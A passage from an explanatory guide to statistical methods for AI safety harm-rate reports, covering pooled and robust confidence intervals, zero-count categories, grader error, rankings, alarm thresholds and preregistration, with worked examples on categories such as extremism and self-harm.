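Twenty intervals can meet this standard even if one of them always misses, as long as the others never do. Suppose each of twenty categories had a rate of 5 per 100,000 turns under the previous model. The auditor labels 20,000 new turns and gives each category a gamma prior with a shape of 4 around its previous rate, as in the regression example. One rate has since risen to 25 per 100,000, and the other nineteen have not changed.

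| Category | True rate per 100,000 | Samples in which the interval contains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the 19 unchanged | 5 | 99.99% |
| The one that rose | 25 | 0.2% |
| Average of all 20 | | 95.0% |

A typical sample has five cases in the category that rose, which gives an interval of 4 to 16 per 100,000. The interval would reach 25 only if the sample had at least 13 cases.

The running example does worse, because nobody fitted its prior to achieve a particular coverage. With priors around GPT-5.2's rates, the intervals for the eleven categories contain the true rates 84% of the time on average. For the three categories whose rates more than doubled, coverage is 79% for hate, 62% for emotional reliance, and less than one in a million for extremism.

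Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) show in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* that this pattern is general. Pooled intervals miss the true value too often for units where it is far from the predicted value, and these are roughly the units for which the pooled estimate is less accurate than the direct one. The data can't identify these units, because the distance depends on the unknown true value. Armstrong and colleagues still defend average coverage, arguing that anyone who pools has already accepted worse estimates for some units in return for better ones overall.

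That defence is weaker for a safety report, whose readers may care about self-harm and not much about the average category. But Armstrong and colleagues note that if each unit, here a harm category, needs its own 95% guarantee, no method can shorten the direct interval by more than about 15% on average. A developer who wants a guarantee for self-harm therefore has to publish something close to the direct interval, however good the pooling model is.

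Other tests of such intervals follow the same pattern. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) combines a randomised trial with observational data, producing intervals 15% to 50% shorter than the trial alone. Average coverage stayed above 95%, but the method allows lower coverage for some subgroups. Fogliato and colleagues warn that people who overlook this may draw unsupported conclusions when testing a claim about a single group.

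Even if the intervals have 95% average coverage over all categories, coverage may be lower for the three categories that a report highlights because they have the highest estimates. Armstrong and colleagues derive a separate correction for units chosen because of their results.

### Treating the fitted spread as known

A pooling model estimates how much the true rates differ between categories, and the simplest intervals treat that estimate as exact. With few categories, that estimate can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, with counts of 0 to 2 in ten categories and 5 in the eleventh, the fitted weight on each category's own count was 0.26. That weight depends on the variance of only eleven counts, which is so imprecise that any weight from 0 to about 0.75 is plausible. The table shows results per 100,000 turns for the category with five cases.

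| Weight on the category's own count | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 5 to 11 |
| 0.26 | 11.6 | 5 to 21 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 7 to 41 |

The direct interval is 8 to 58. If the true rate is 25, only the last of the three pooled intervals contains it. An auditor who reported the middle one would ignore the uncertainty about the weight.

A full Bayesian analysis puts a prior on the spread and averages over all the plausible weights. A simpler remedy, which Carl Morris proposed in 1983 for data that follow a bell curve, adds

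2*D*²(1 − *w*)²/(*k* − 2)

to the variance of the pooled estimate, where *D* is the distance between the direct estimate and the value the model pulls it towards. With eleven categories and a weight of 0.2, a category three standard errors from that value gets an interval 2.7 times as wide. A category close to the common value gets almost no adjustment, so most of the extra width goes to the outliers.

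### Robust intervals

Even the exact spread would not settle the matter, because distributions with the same spread can have different shapes. If the true values follow a bell curve, the pooled 95% interval is

pooled estimate ± 1.96 × √*w* × *s*,

where *s* is the standard error of the direct estimate. Armstrong and colleagues prove that with other distributions, average coverage can fall as low as 74%. The danger is greatest when *w* is close to zero. If *w* is at least 0.3, the loss is less than 5 percentage points.

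Their robust interval has the same centre but a different width:

pooled estimate ± *c* × *w* × *s*.

The choice of *c* depends on *b*, the bias of each pooled estimate divided by its standard error, *ws*. An interval with multiplier *c* misses the true value with probability Φ(−*c* − *b*) + Φ(−*c* + *b*), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The individual biases are unknown, but the average of *b*² over all units must equal *s*²/σ², where σ is the spread of the true values. A computer finds the highest average miss rate that any distribution of *b* meeting this condition could produce, and chooses *c* so that this rate is 5%.

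With a weight of 0.2, the average of *b*² is 4 and *c* is about 7.2. The robust interval extends 1.44*s* on each side, compared with 0.88*s* for the bell-curve version and 1.96*s* for the direct interval. At that weight, the bell-curve version's average coverage could be as low as 88%. When the true values follow a bell curve, adding an estimate of how heavy the distribution's tails are shortens the robust interval. It is then at most about 11% longer than the bell-curve version, provided *w* is at least 0.1.

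In simulations with 100 to 500 units, average coverage of the robust intervals never fell below about 92% when the measurement errors followed a bell curve, but it fell to 88% with skewed errors and only ten observations per unit. Coverage of the bell-curve intervals fell below 80% in some settings. Armstrong and colleagues also used the method to estimate how growing up in each of 595 areas of the United States affects children's later incomes. The robust 90% intervals were 75% to 88% shorter than the direct ones. More than 90% of the weights were below 0.3, and the bell-curve intervals could have missed the true value 23% to 28% of the time instead of 10%.

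The theory assumes enough units to estimate the spread and the tails from the data. A developer with eleven harm categories, far fewer than the 595 areas, would largely have to assume both. Counts of rare events are also skewed, although Armstrong and colleagues describe a version of the method for Poisson counts. A robust interval guarantees only average coverage across categories, so it would not ensure coverage for the category that rose to 25.

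### What a count of zero adds

When a category has no cases, its pooled estimate comes entirely from elsewhere. The table compares each model's 95% interval for extremism in the running example before and after the sample. All figures are per 100,000 turns, and the true rate is 4.6.

| Model | Interval before the sample | Estimate after 0 cases in 20,000 turns | Interval after the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
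| Direct, exact interval | none | 0 | 0 to 18 |
| Gamma-Poisson | 0.1 to 130 | 2.8 | 0.01 to 13 |
| Log-odds | 2.6 to 120 | 6.4 | 1.2 to 17 |
| Prior around GPT-5.2's rate | 0.2 to 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.9 |

With the prior around the old rate, the sample changes almost nothing. A reader who saw only "0.9 (0.2 to 1.9)" could easily think that 20,000 turns had established that extremism was rare. With the two broader priors, the sample lowers the upper limit to near the direct one, but the lower limits differ by a factor of about a hundred because the priors have different shapes. A developer can disclose this by printing the intervals from before and after the sample side by side.

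Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, propose using a whole set of priors and reporting the range of results. They introduce the idea with a coin that has come up heads three times in ten. The same simple version works for a harm rate. If a prior has mean *m* and counts for as much as *n*₀ turns, then *y* cases in *n* turns give an estimate of

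(*n*₀*m* + *y*)/(*n*₀ + *n*).

Suppose the auditor accepts any prior mean from 1 to 20 cases per 100,000 turns and any prior weight from 10,000 to 40,000 turns. With no cases in 20,000 turns, the estimate ranges from 0.3 to 13 per 100,000. With 32 cases in 700,000 turns, it ranges from 4.4 to 5.4. The width of each range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, which readers can't see from a single interval. The auditor still has to choose which prior means and weights to accept, and a wide enough choice would make any small sample look uninformative.

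The full method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also weights tasks by how often users request them and can give the chance of a run without failures. At 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 replies, for example, a customer who receives 10,000 replies has about a 69% chance of seeing none. This calculation assumes the replies are independent, and the researchers say the method does not suit agents or long conversations, where one failure can lead to another.

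### Checking intervals against known answers

A developer with 700,000 labelled turns can treat them as the whole population, repeatedly draw 20,000 at random, fit the model to each sample and count how often the intervals contain the rates in the full set. Kawano and colleagues tested their estimators this way on a benchmark with every answer known, and average coverage was 93% to 95%. The developer should list coverage for each category, because the average can look perfect even when coverage in a category is poor, as in the example with twenty categories.

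Coverage alone can also reward intervals that are needlessly wide. Kawano and colleagues therefore use the interval score as well, which for a 95% interval is

width + 40 × the distance by which the interval misses the true value.

Lower scores are better. In the example with twenty categories, suppose each of the nineteen unchanged categories has one case and the category that rose has five. For each unchanged category, the pooled interval scores about 9 and the exact interval 28. For the category that rose, the pooled interval scores about 381 and the exact interval 50. The total is 545 for the pooled intervals and 577 for the exact ones, so one bad miss offsets nearly all the benefit of nineteen shorter intervals.

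Subsampling mixes turns from every week, so it can't show whether a model adapts to change. To test that, the developer can fit the model to twelve weeks of data, forecast a range for each category's count in the thirteenth, and check whether the actual count falls inside it. The range has to allow for chance variation in the new week's sample. Even if the self-harm rate stays at 3.7 per 100,000, a week with 77,000 labelled turns could easily have anywhere from zero to six cases. Over thirteen such forecasts for eleven categories, counts should fall outside a good model's ranges about seven times at most. If most of these misses are in one category or follow a change to the system prompt, the model is adapting too slowly.

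Forecasts also need a score that uses the size of each error. Williams and colleagues used the binomial log-likelihood, which for *K* cases in *N* turns and a predicted rate *p* gives a loss of

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*.

This loss is lowest on average when *p* is the true rate, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a higher or lower rate than they believe. A forecast of zero gets an infinite loss if even one case appears.

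However, the total is a poor guide to how well a model predicts rare harms. OpenAI's simulation predicted 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism, and the measured rate was 4.6. For fabricated facts, it predicted 127 and the measured rate was 322. The error for extremism was proportionally larger, but the error for fabricated facts affected the total about 40 times as much, so scores need a breakdown by category. The formula also tests only a single predicted rate. To test the stated uncertainty, the developer can average the probability of the observed count over all the rates that the model treats as plausible. A model whose interval is too narrow then scores badly when the observed count is far from what it predicted.

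All of these checks use labels from the same grader. If the grader wrongly flags jokes as extremism, the full set and every subsample contain the same mistake, and the intervals will still pass the checks.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

| Source of error | Size in an earlier example, per 100,000 turns | Place in a standard interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 0 cases in 20,000 turns fit any rate from 0 to 18 | Included |
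| Grader | Extremism measured at 14.1 when the true rate is 4.6 | Left out, unless the model includes the grader's error rates |
| Missing traffic | Self-harm between 2.2 and 6.2 overall when the measured part has 3.7 | Left out |
| Change over time | Rates that rise and fall from week to week | Left out, unless the model has a term for weeks |

More data reduces only the first of these errors, so the others can dominate in a large sample. Kawano and colleagues showed this with PRISM, the collection of rated conversations. They sampled replies that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the rest, then computed intervals as if the samples were random. The correlation between a reply's rating and its selection was tiny (0.029 in one setting). But as the samples grew, the bias stayed the same while the intervals narrowed, so coverage fell far below 95%.

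Change over time can matter as much as a new model. Williams and colleagues found that in OpenAI's data, the median category varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They left GPT-5.4 out of this comparison because its data covered too little of its deployment.

Sampling error must explain some of that variation. OpenAI's 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 cover about seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. At that model's self-harm rate, a week has between one and two cases on average, so the weekly rate would vary a lot even if the underlying rate stayed the same. Large swings are more likely to be real in common categories such as fabricated facts, which have about 70 cases a week.

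A developer can add this variation to the interval. OpenAI's extremism rate of 4.6 is based on 32 cases, which gives a relative error of 18% and a rough 95% interval of 3.3 to 6.5 for the two weeks measured in March 2026. Suppose true weekly rates typically vary by 30% around their long-run level (an invented figure) and each week varies independently. A two-week average then typically differs from the long-run rate by about 21%. Combining this with the 18% error widens the interval to 2.7 to 7.9 for GPT-5.4's rate in general.

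The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks. Its publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. It evaluates 22 models on three benchmarks. Intervals for the broader measure are wider, and two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the broader measure.

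Multilevel models gave narrower intervals for the broader measure than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, recommends that evaluators state their model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. This disclosure is even more important in a harm report, because zero or one case is too little data to correct a bad assumption, whereas the data on common benchmarks can do so.

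### What to print for each category

A developer should publish at least the number of cases and the number of labelled turns, so that anyone can compute a direct interval or fit a different model. A pooled estimate should appear beside the direct one, under its own heading. The row for extremism in the running example could look like this, with rates per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Cases | Turns labelled | Direct rate (exact 95% interval) | Pooled rate (95% interval) | Pooled rate under other priors | Cases that trigger a review |
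| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremism | 0 | 20,000 | 0 (0 to 18) | 2.8 (0.01 to 13) | 0.9 to 6.4 | 3 |

A note under the table should state that the pooled rate for this row comes entirely from other categories, and that both intervals account only for sampling error. It should also give the sample's dates, the traffic it excludes, and the versions of the policy and the grader. If experts have tested the grader, the note can give a higher upper limit that allows for the violations the grader misses.

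Many agencies withhold figures that rest on too little data. *evalstats*, the software that Arawjo published with his advice on AI evaluation, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, or for fewer than 15 human labels when it corrects an automated judge. A sample of 20,000 turns with no cases of extremism would meet this minimum, so harm reports need a minimum number of cases, such as the ten events US health statisticians require. The study of American school tests suggests that modelled figures could have a lower minimum than direct ones, though test scores are much easier to predict than rare harms.

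When a category falls below the minimum, a developer can leave out the single-number rate and still publish the count, the number of turns and the interval. Withholding the whole row would be a mistake, because readers couldn't tell whether there were no cases or a handful of very serious ones. Even zero cases in 20,000 turns is evidence that the rate is below about 18 per 100,000.

Modelled rates may also not sum to the same total as the direct rates, which in the running example is 315 per 100,000. Gamma-Poisson pooling preserves that total because it moves every estimate the same share of the way to their average. The estimates based on GPT-5.2's rates sum to 282. Statistical agencies often scale such estimates to match the direct total, which here would mean multiplying each by 1.12. That would raise sexual content from 126 to 141, further from its true rate of 110.2, and extremism only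 from 0.9 to 1.0. The direct total is based on 63 cases and has a relative error of about 13%, so a gap of 10% could be chance. With a sample this small, it makes more sense to publish both totals than to scale the estimates to match.

### Rankings and comparisons

Readers of a table look for the worst entry, and neither direct nor pooled rates identify it reliably when sample sizes differ. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, simulated cancer death rates for US counties, with true rates independent of location and population. The average county population was 80,000. Among the tenth of counties with the highest observed rates, the expected average population was 16,000, because small counties have the noisiest rates. Among the tenth with the highest pooled rates, it was 190,000, because pooling pulls small counties' rates towards the middle more than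 large counties' rates.

The same would happen in a ranking of languages by harm rate. Direct rates would put languages with a few hundred labelled turns at the top and bottom. Pooled rates would put English and Spanish near the extremes, and could make a language with little data look average even if it had a serious problem.

Gelman and Price suggest drawing many sets of plausible true rates from the fitted model and ranking each set. A county with no data then appears in the top tenth in a tenth of the draws, as it should. They consider a series of different maps too confusing for most audiences, but a developer can summarize the draws as a probability. In the running example, self-harm had two cases and non-violent wrongdoing had one, and the gamma-Poisson model gives about a 70% chance that self-harm is more common. Self-harm is actually a third as common, but readers can at least see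 from the 70% figure that the order is uncertain.

Comparing many categories also makes some look different by chance. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that partial pooling handles this better than widening the intervals. In their example, a programme for premature and underweight babies had a clear effect at seven of eight sites, using ordinary 95% intervals. The Bonferroni correction widens every interval and leaves five clear effects. Partial pooling instead moves the sites' estimates closer together, which makes differences between them smaller and false claims rarer.

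Gelman and colleagues' argument holds only if the sites resemble one another about as much as the model assumes. It also concerns the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. In safety monitoring, failing to report a real difference is often worse, and pooling makes that more likely when one category changes and the others don't.

### Alarms based on unpooled counts

For this reason, the test for a new or growing harm should use the raw count. The developer finds the smallest count for which the probability of seeing that many cases or more at the previous rate is below 0.05/11. Dividing by eleven, the number of categories, limits false alarms to at most about 5% of reports. The threshold is three cases for extremism, where 0.18 are expected at GPT-5.2's rate, and eight for emotional reliance, where 2.5 are expected.

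In the running example, only emotional reliance meets its threshold, and that alarm is correct. The test would usually miss the increase in extremism, because at the true rate of 4.6, only about 7% of samples of 20,000 turns contain three or more cases. OpenAI's full sample would clearly show the increase, with about 32 cases where the old rate predicts six.

A newly named harm has no previous rate, so a pooling model would start from the rates of other categories, which may be unrelated. The developer can instead set the threshold for investigating by severity. One confirmed case of help with a mass-casualty attack justifies an investigation, whatever rate a model estimates. The count should stay in the published table even if the investigation finds no other cases.

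### Who chooses the model

The running example now has four defensible sets of estimates from the same 63 cases: direct, gamma-Poisson, log-odds and the one based on GPT-5.2's rates. A developer who picked the lowest estimate for every category would report rates that sum to 261 per 100,000, and a critic who picked the highest would get 343. The true sum is 311.5. Using one method for the whole table narrows this range, but a developer could still try all four and publish whichever made the new model look best.

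Cross-validation can replace part of this discretion with a rule, provided the developer names the candidate models and the scoring method in advance. Some discretion will remain, because with few cases several models will score about equally well.

Preregistration, in which researchers publicly file their plan before they see the results, covers more of the choices. For a harm report, the plan would fix the categories, the grading prompts, the sampling probabilities, the model with its priors, and the alarm thresholds. Williams and colleagues also fixed their measurement window in advance, from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release, so they could not later pick two weeks with few incidents. Readers can see their two later corrections to the forecast comparison, both unfavorable to OpenAI's own method, because the original filing is public. A developer can still register a model that makes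 its results look good, and researchers can't foresee every problem in the data when they write the plan.

An outside auditor can fit other models and priors to the published counts in an afternoon. Checking the counts is harder, because only the developer can draw a random sample from its logs. The developer could first fix the list of eligible turns, and the auditor could then supply the random numbers used to select from it. The auditor's own experts could label the turns that the grader flagged and a weighted sample of the rest, which would test the developer's labels as well as its statistics.
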